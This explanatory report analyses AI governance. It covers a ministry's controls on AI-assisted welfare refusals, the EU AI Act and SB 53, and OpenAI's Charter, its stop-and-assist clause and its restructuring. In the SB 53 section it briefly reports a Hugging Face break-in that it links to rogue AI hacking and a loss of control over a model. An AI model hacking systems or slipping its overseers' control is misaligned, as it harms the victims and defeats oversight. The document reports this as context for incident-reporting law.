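| Conditional controls | Returns all refusals to caseworkers if appeals overturn more than 5% of AI-assisted refusals in a month |
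| Defence in depth | Limits access, logs every recommendation, rechecks a random sample and reports incidents |
| Sociotechnical implementation | Redesigns jobs, trains caseworkers, names the official responsible for each decision and lets staff overrule the AI |
| Learning and revision | Reviews errors, near misses, model updates and dependence on suppliers every quarter |

If progress slows, the AI keeps summarising medical files and drafting letters, and the ministry has spent little on preparations it didn't need. If progress continues, the tests show when a model can handle simple approvals, and the ministry might delegate those while people still decide refusals. If progress accelerates, the supplier may replace the model several times between quarterly reviews, so the ministry would have to retest it after every update.

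Xavier wants controls like the 5% rule to take effect automatically, whereas Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses to AI milestones in national policy. Both positions are reasonable, because a national ban is harder to reverse than a ministry's decision to switch off its own software, which it can turn back on a week later.

The ministry can switch the software off only if it still has enough caseworkers to do the work without it. If it has cut half of them since adopting the AI, it may have to leave a faulty system running. More generally, Herrera writes that a technology becomes infrastructure when people organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption.

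A weakness in radical optionality is that dependence on AI grows while governments hold back from regulating. That dependence can be hard to undo, which is the same worry Winter and Bullock have about regulations. Better reporting and testing would not stop it. A ministry that relies on AI could keep enough trained staff to work without it, and insist on contracts that let the ministry change supplier. Both measures cost money, and a minister under pressure to show savings may refuse to fund them.

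Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. The framework also leaves each institution to set the hardest numbers, such as the 5% in the example. It is probably most useful as a checklist that makes officials settle who is responsible for a decision before they buy the software.

### What European experts wanted and expected

Ojanen and colleagues ran the survey of European experts as a Policy Delphi, which uses several rounds of questions to bring out disagreements as well as shared priorities. They asked which policies the experts wanted and which they thought likely. They invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round, in April and May 2024, and 19 in the second, in May and June. In all, 29 people took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

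About 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Four in five opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep EU rules useful as AI changed, the experts ranked enforcement resources first and regulatory sandboxes last, although the EU increasingly favours sandboxes.

The table gives average scores from the first round, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

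| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years | 3.3 | 2.7 |

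The experts scored every policy as more desirable than likely, with the widest gaps for global governance and citizen participation. But when they ranked five priorities for AI governance, they placed citizen participation last, by a small margin.

The percentages are only a rough guide because so few people responded, and most of them worked on policy or regulation. The second round also asked new questions instead of letting the same people reconsider their answers. But events since the EU began applying its rules have supported the emphasis on enforcement.

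### The EU AI Act

The EU prepares for uncertainty about AI by setting a regulatory threshold that it can change later. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above it.

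The power to designate is important because training size is an incomplete guide. Xavier notes that recent gains have also come from further training after the initial stage and from giving models more computing power while they answer. However, the Commission cannot change the fact that the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

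Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. The Commission may evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

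The EU's staff and institutions are weaker than its legal powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint and notes that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March, seven months after the deadline. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

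Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check figures such as computing use and test results itself. That seems the right priority, because a right to demand documents is much less useful to an agency that can't tell whether the documents are accurate.

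### California's SB 53

California relies more on disclosure. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. This procedure is slower than the EU's, but it leaves the decision with elected politicians.

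SB 53's revenue threshold reduces the danger that early rules will entrench large companies. In California, the companies' influence was felt mainly through industry lobbying that weakened the bill before it passed (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Winter and Bullock note that the extra protection covers only employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks.

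SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the legislature had required companies to report near misses from the start, it would have learned more, at very little cost to them.

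New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In December, California lawmakers introduced more bills, including some on independent oversight and on self-improving AI, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### A federal law?

Congress has not passed a comparable law, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In June, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.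 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators have considered a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would supply the power to act that radical optionality lacks. As of December, neither draft was law, and nobody had formally introduced the House one, according to Newsweek. A new Congress convenes on 3 January.

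Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually replace many state ones, but only after Congress has decided what those rules are. They opposed a 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Because Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, they feared that a suspension would last and that nothing would replace the state laws.

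The House draft is an improvement by that standard, because it includes federal duties and its bar on state laws expires. But if Congress passed it in 2027, the bar would last until 2030, covering the years when the shortest forecasts expect AGI. If the federal duties proved too weak, the states could not compensate in time.

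## What does OpenAI's Charter commit it to?

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still a non-profit laboratory. In about 400 words, the Charter set out a mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and four commitments about how to pursue it. OpenAI intended to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else succeed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure whose signatories included legal scholars and former OpenAI employees.

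### The four commitments

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It left itself to decide how much concentration is undue. It said its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes to a beneficiary, was to humanity. It also showed good foresight in expecting to need a great deal of money and promising to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

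On long-term safety, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. This commitment includes the stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a suitable project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first.

OpenAI also committed itself to technical leadership, arguing that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affects society. This commitment is in tension with its worry about a race, because a laboratory that insists on staying at the frontier gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The Charter's only remedy is the promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, and that promise applies only once AGI is close.

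Finally, OpenAI promised to cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 this meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Stating this reason in advance let outsiders check it against what OpenAI later did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing safety but also competition, which the Charter had not given as a reason to publish less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that month that the company might not have been as open as people wanted, but said it had distributed the technology widely (The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

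### Guidance without a forecast

At the top of the Charter, OpenAI writes that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain" but that the Charter "will guide us" throughout AGI's development. OpenAI claims to have settled in advance how it will make decisions, whenever AGI arrives, and does not try to predict the date.

How good that claim is depends on what the Charter is for. A charter can bind the people who run a company, guide their judgement, or give outsiders a standard for criticising them. Suppose a government offers an AI company a huge contract to monitor its citizens. A charter binds the company if it clearly rules out the contract and someone who opposes the contract has the power to block it. To guide the company, it only needs to prompt honest directors to ask whether the contract would concentrate power unduly. Outsiders can use it as a standard only if they find out about the contract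 and can compare it with a published promise.

OpenAI's Charter is best suited to guiding the organization's own decisions. Most of its wording is too general to bind anyone, but a director who took it seriously would ask different questions from one who thought only about profit. It works less well as a standard for critics to judge OpenAI by, because words such as "unduly" make a breach hard to prove. But Altman said in 2018 that OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable".

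OpenAI also tried to make the Charter binding. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes (Hedley and colleagues). Whether anyone could enforce these agreements is a legal question, but a court would also need to know what the Charter requires, and even its most specific promise leaves a lot open.

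### What the stop-and-assist clause requires

Under the clause, OpenAI must give up competing with another project and help it instead if that project is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI says it will work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

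OpenAI does not explain whose values a project must share to count as value-aligned. The natural reading is that it must share OpenAI's mission, which would allow a company, a university or a government to qualify. Hedley and colleagues read the clause this broadly. In 2025, OpenAI had told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America in AI by 2030. Hedley and colleagues replied in their letter that if an American organisation had to build AGI first, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. On a stricter reading, a value-aligned project might also have to share OpenAI's views on who should have access to AGI, and few rivals would then qualify.

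"Safety-conscious" is a weaker requirement than "safe", because a developer could take the dangers very seriously and still not know how to control what it was building. Read literally, the Charter would require OpenAI to help this developer, although OpenAI could presumably make better safety work a condition of its help.

The phrase "before we do" could cover any project that comes close to building AGI while OpenAI has not yet built it, or only a project that is likely to beat OpenAI. A rival six weeks behind OpenAI would count under the broader meaning but not under the narrower one. The broader meaning fits the clause's purpose better, since OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

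The clause also doesn't specify who decides when it applies. By default the decision falls to OpenAI's leaders, who would have to declare that a competitor was probably about to succeed and that OpenAI should stop competing. They would have to estimate the competitor's chances without seeing its unreleased models. OpenAI handled a similar problem differently in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which requires an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could insist on a panel, but nobody with similar leverage was negotiating for the public.

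It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. To "stop competing" could mean ending work on larger models while continuing to sell existing ones, or closing much of the business. Assistance could range from sharing safety research to a full merger. In his 2023 interview with Fridman, Altman listed the ability to "merge with another org" among the advantages of non-profit control (The Singju Post). A merger would need the other organisation's consent, and competition authorities might object if two leading AI companies combined. But OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, so the uncertainty about assistance doesn't excuse it from keeping that part of the promise.

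The suggested trigger binds OpenAI very little, because "typical" implies that there are other triggers and "might be" makes even this one an illustration. A rival's chance of success, whether 40% or 55%, would not automatically determine whether OpenAI had to stop. OpenAI's firm commitment is to act when a rival "comes close", which is a vague condition.

The example is still useful because it indicates that OpenAI thought of closeness in years, so it would have to stop well before a rival finished. It also gives critics a number to argue about, but that number works badly when several companies are competing.

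### A race in which nobody meets the trigger

Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will build AGI within two years. The chance of being first is 30% for Rival A, 20% for OpenAI and 10% for Rival B. AGI will probably be built in that time, but no single project has a better-than-even chance of building it first. If OpenAI waited for a project with those odds, it would keep competing.

The problem gets worse with more companies, because three equally strong projects can each have at most a one-in-three chance of being first, even if AGI is certain to arrive within the two years. Under this reading, no project can meet the trigger in an evenly matched race among three or more, which is the kind of race the clause was supposed to prevent. The drafting made more sense given OpenAI's origins. According to Hedley and colleagues, DeepMind was the only major company explicitly trying to build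 AGI when Altman and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015.

Perhaps "success" means building AGI within two years, whether or not another project does so first. Then the result depends on how quickly the projects that aren't first catch up. The table assumes that each of them has the same chance of building AGI before the two years are over.

| Chance of building AGI within two years | Rival A | OpenAI | Rival B |
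|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| At all, if losers catch up half the time | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| At all, if losers catch up nine times in ten | 57% | 56% | 55% |

In the last row, all three projects pass the threshold, including the one least likely to win. OpenAI would then have to choose which rival to assist, and the Charter's only criteria are whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. A small change in how far the losers are behind the winner increases the number of qualifying projects from zero to three.

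A better trigger would treat whether AGI is near and whom to help as separate questions. OpenAI could promise to act once it thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive within two years, whoever was ahead, and then look for the most careful project with a realistic chance of succeeding. In the example, it would start talking to Rival A immediately if Rival A was careful enough.

However, helping Rival A would be in tension with the Charter's commitment to avoid undue concentrations of power. If OpenAI's whole chance of being first passed to Rival A, that one organisation would have a 50% chance of controlling the first AGI. It is difficult to judge whether a less crowded race is worth more concentrated power, but under the clause, reducing competition takes priority.

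### Had a rival triggered the clause by March 2026?

In March 2026, a critic argued that the condition had been met and that OpenAI should stop competing. The critic cited Altman's forecasts of when AGI would arrive and public rankings that placed rivals' models above OpenAI's. The argument holds only if AGI was probably less than two years away, a rival was closer to it than OpenAI, and that rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious.

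Altman's forecasts support the claim about timing less than they seem to. Hedley and colleagues note that he was quoted in January 2025 as saying that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". The term ends in January 2029, about 34 months after March 2026. If "probably" meant a 60% chance, spread evenly over those months, the chance of someone building AGI in the first 24 months would be about 42%. It would exceed 50% only if Altman's overall figure was above roughly 71%. In mid-2025 he also wrote that "the takeoff has started", according to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct*, but that gives neither a probability nor a date.

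A later statement better indicates what OpenAI expected. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI working with its own researchers. March 2028 is exactly two years after the critic's argument, and the prediction falls well short of systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Metaculus's median forecast was also several years later than March 2028.

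This part of the argument became stronger in November, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Company leaders have reasons to exaggerate how close AGI is, but critics can fairly use Altman's own forecasts to assess his company's promises.

The rankings are weaker evidence. They compare released models on tasks that testers or users choose, while the strongest systems may still be unreleased. The order also changes every few months, so ranking first in March does not give a company a better-than-even chance of building AGI by 2028. On the broader reading of "before we do", a rival wouldn't need to lead, only to be close to AGI, but the rankings don't show how close anyone is.

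They also don't show whether a rival is careful. Anthropic received the top overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer, which is some evidence of care and would make it hard for OpenAI to dismiss Anthropic as careless about safety.

OpenAI could more easily claim that Anthropic does not share its values. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). People who admired the refusal might consider Anthropic the more value-aligned company, while others might object to a private company setting limits on an elected government. In 2025, Hedley and colleagues asked whether OpenAI thought the other leading companies were not aligned with its mission and,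 if so, why. That is still the right question, because OpenAI would never have to keep its promise if it considered none of its rivals value-aligned.

The critic's argument therefore does not show that OpenAI broke the Charter in March 2026, but it is reasonable to ask OpenAI to explain how it reads the clause. If OpenAI thinks the clause doesn't apply, it could say whether this is because AGI is too far off, because no rival is close enough, or because no rival qualifies. Others could later check or dispute any of these answers.

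OpenAI's launch slogan for GPT-6 Astra, "Welcome to the AGI era", has since complicated the question, though it should not be treated as a considered judgement that AGI exists. Taken literally, it would mean that OpenAI had reached AGI itself, leaving no rival to assist under the clause.

### What changed in "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is the same as in the Charter. The table compares how the documents treat particular subjects.

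| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No mention |
| Working with others | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Expect periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI developers before going further |
| Concentration of power | Avoid enabling uses that concentrate it unduly | Resist it, and make key decisions about AI through democratic processes |
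| Duty to humanity | "Primary fiduciary duty", with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest | No fiduciary duty or mention of conflicts of interest |
| Publishing research | Publish most of it now, less later | No mention |
| Changing course | Expect to publish less as safety and security concerns grow | Update positions as OpenAI learns, and be open about when, how and why its principles change |

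OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times in the Charter. Altman uses the word once in the longer 2026 document, to say the company is committed to doing its part to improve on the past. TechRadar found the new principles softer and more flexible, with "more room for maneuver" for OpenAI. That seems right about the wording, although a vague commitment can leave a company just as much room.

Some criticism of OpenAI's updated principles went too far. Kashmir Reader's *Sam Altman has five new principles for OpenAI* (2026) said the company was competing hard with rivals "it once promised to help", but OpenAI had promised to help only a suitable rival that was close to building AGI. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* took one passage to imply that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone. Altman's example in that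 passage, that OpenAI may have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient, is closer to a safety precaution.

The nearest thing to a replacement for the stop-and-assist clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems, before it goes further. This suits the three-way race better than the original clause because nobody has to pick a winner, the leading companies could slow down together, and they could collaborate more than once. It is also easier to imagine OpenAI following through, since it would not have to hand its work to a competitor.

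But Altman says only that OpenAI expects such periods, so it would be hard to accuse the company of breaking a promise if none occurred. He does not say what would trigger one, even as an example, or who would judge whether the problems had been solved. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would stop alone if the other companies refused to collaborate. The 2018 clause had many gaps, but it committed OpenAI to make a sacrifice even if no other company did.

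OpenAI has since described in more detail what it wants from collaboration. In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki supported an international organisation that would help the world slow frontier development when needed. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Does the Charter still apply?

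Altman does not withdraw or even mention the Charter in "Our principles", but several news reports treated the new document as a replacement. Desmarais called it an update and compared it with the "2018 version", and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that Altman was "rewriting" the company's principles.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on 16 August 2026, almost four months later, with the stop-and-assist clause intact, and described it as the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. But in its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guided its work, and linked to the April document. So for at least several months, OpenAI presented both documents as current without explaining how they fitted together.

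If the Charter still applies, the new principles add to it and OpenAI remains committed to stop and assist. If the new principles replace it, OpenAI has dropped its most specific promise about a race to AGI without saying so, which would be hard to reconcile with Altman's new pledge to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. The evidence up to August favours the first possibility, since OpenAI could have removed the page if it wanted to end the commitment. But a promise that the company leaves online and never discusses is unlikely to influence its decisions much.

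### Room to revise a promise

Altman has a good argument for adaptability. He recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because it did not know what effects this would have. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but it led OpenAI to release its systems in stages and learn from each one. If OpenAI had permanently bound itself to its fears about GPT-2, it would have made worse decisions later. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that the adaptability principle explicitly reserves OpenAI's right to change course.

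OpenAI changed its mind about the risk of GPT-2 after seeing evidence, but the stop-and-assist clause covers a situation in which the company would have strong commercial reasons to continue, whatever the evidence about risk. Its founders could agree to the clause fairly easily in 2018. By April 2026, Kashmir Reader reported, OpenAI was worth more than $800 billion, and stopping would have cost its investors and employees enormous sums. The clause commits OpenAI to little if the company can drop it as soon as it becomes expensive.

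Google faced a similar choice over its AI principles. It published them in June 2018, after employees protested about its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. In February 2025, it removed the list. The new version relies on more general commitments, such as human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

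Google's old list was much easier to apply than OpenAI's clause. An employee could compare a proposed weapons contract with the list and see a conflict without estimating anyone's chance of building AGI. When Google deleted the list, journalists and staff could see exactly what had been removed, and the company had to defend the change. OpenAI instead left its old text in place and published a new one beside it, so outsiders have had to guess whether anything changed.

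New evidence that a safeguard doesn't work is a good reason to drop it. Competition, the reason Google gave, is a weaker one, because the founders of an AI company can expect competition from the start, and OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause specifically to deal with it. Some competitive arguments are still reasonable. When Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, it argued that a company's restraint might only hand business to a less careful rival. But the stop-and-assist clause already allows for that, since it doesn't require OpenAI to give way to a careless project.

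Two better reasons to revise the clause are that its suggested trigger fails in a race among several companies and that combining two of the strongest laboratories could put too much power in one place. OpenAI could fix the trigger and keep the clause's purpose by promising to seek a joint slowdown, or to offer help to a more careful project, once AGI looked more likely than not within two years. It could let outsiders check that judgement, as it agreed to do for Microsoft, and give several months' notice before weakening the promise. These changes would still let OpenAI learn from experience, but would make the promise harder to abandon during the race.

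## Who can enforce OpenAI's founding purpose?

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which made it a Delaware non-profit in December 2015, states a legal purpose that its directors have a duty to pursue. OpenAI's other founding text, the better-known Charter of 2018, is a statement of principles on the company's website and has less legal force.

The original certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry. It states OpenAI's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". It also irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to that purpose and rules out private gain. By 2025 the certificate stated the purpose in much the same words as the Charter's mission. OpenAI's bylaws had made the directors its only members, so the same people ran the charity, elected the board and voted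 on amendments to the certificate. The legal purpose is therefore harder to change than a web page, but the directors could always vote to amend it.

The campaigners behind the April 2025 open letter, who now publish as Not For Private Gain, cite Delaware authority that directors have no power to take an action that clearly threatens a charity's purpose. A court can refuse to treat such a transaction as binding even if directors with no personal stake approved it. The Charter had no comparable status, so a director who ignored its stop-and-assist clause would not automatically break the law. A critic could still use the clause in court as evidence of what OpenAI thought its purpose required.

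### Who may sue

A charity has no owners, and courts generally let only the state's attorney general and a few people with a special connection to the charity, such as directors, sue over its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because it holds charitable assets there.

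The law is different for a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business has taken since October 2025. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. If a product would earn $5 billion but do modest damage to the public benefit, the directors could lawfully launch it or drop it. Delaware's statute protects either decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

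Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In their April letter, the campaigners objected that only people with a strong financial reason to favour profit would be able to sue. That is true of investors, but OpenAI's non-profit is also a shareholder and owns far more than 2%. It could sue on the mission's behalf if its directors wanted to, although replacing the company's directors would be easier.

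### The board

In 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but donors had given it $130.5 million. It created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI itself was reserved for the non-profit to govern.

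On paper, OpenAI's directors were well placed to enforce its founding purpose. Their first duty was to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Some investors considered suing. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

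The board lost because the people and computing power that made OpenAI valuable could go elsewhere, which would have left the directors in charge of very little. Many employees also owned equity that the crisis put at risk. No court overruled the board, and a law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

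The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a founding purpose, because the directors complained about Altman's candour, did not accuse him of breaching the Charter, and gave staff almost no details. A board that published a specific safety reason might keep more of its employees. But any future director considering dismissing OpenAI's chief executive will remember what happened to the directors who dismissed Altman.

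### The attorneys general and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its non-profit. A public benefit corporation would run everything, and the non-profit would become a charity for causes such as health and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. The April letter urged both attorneys general to stop the plan. A separate group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

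By then OpenAI had changed the plan, announcing in early May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. Jennings attributes the change to prompting by her and Bonta. The campaigners thought the new version still fell short. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the agreement governing OpenAI's existing company put the mission above everything else. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to do the same unless OpenAI wrote it into the new certificate.

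The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" it. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), compares the arrangements before and after the restructuring.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
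| Non-profit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and can veto on safety and security |
| Non-profit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all returns above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the non-profit | Not mentioned | No special right |
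| Stop-and-assist clause | In force | Not mentioned | Kept with the rest of the Charter |

The attorneys general turned a plan to end non-profit control of OpenAI into one that kept part of it, without a lawsuit. This is the best evidence that anyone outside OpenAI can hold it to its purpose. But the attorneys general had unusual leverage, because OpenAI wanted a deal that they could have delayed for years in court. They have less now that the deal is complete.

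The public also lost a good deal. Under the caps, most of the money would have gone to the non-profit if OpenAI had become as valuable as its founders hoped. Microsoft's stake, at $135 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), was slightly larger than the non-profit's. The non-profit will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion before the non-profit received the extra shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this arrangement gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

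### What the memorandum requires

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains Bonta's conditions, and Jennings set out a very similar list. Under the most important condition, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On other issues, they can balance the mission against profit in the usual way.

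The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee must have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have published a full definition of a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that can attack computer networks clearly counts as one, but a government contract to monitor citizens might not. If it doesn't, the directors could weigh the revenue against the harm. The campaigners regret that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

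The memorandum also gives the Charter some legal weight for the first time. It requires OpenAI's company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. OpenAI left the Charter online after publishing its new principles in April 2026, but this is weak evidence of what it intends, because removing the page would have broken the agreement with California.

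The protection is still weak. According to Not For Private Gain, the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation included it, which it does not. The memorandum also has no rule about amending the Charter. If OpenAI amended it, Bonta could object that the agreement meant the October 2025 text, and OpenAI could reply that it promised only to publish whatever its current Charter was. Bonta would have a simple case if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but a hard one if OpenAI kept it online and ignored it.

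Other terms mainly let the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. The company must report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The non-profit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a significant cut in its own powers. He can hire experts to review such a change at the non-profit's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

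Bonta gets notice of these changes but cannot veto them, so he would have three weeks to decide whether to sue. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the court would decide the remedy. The non-profit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

An attorney general is also an elected state politician. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and economic growth in California, and its first listed promise is to keep OpenAI's headquarters there. Bonta can reasonably want this, but it does not benefit the rest of humanity.

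### Musk v. Altman

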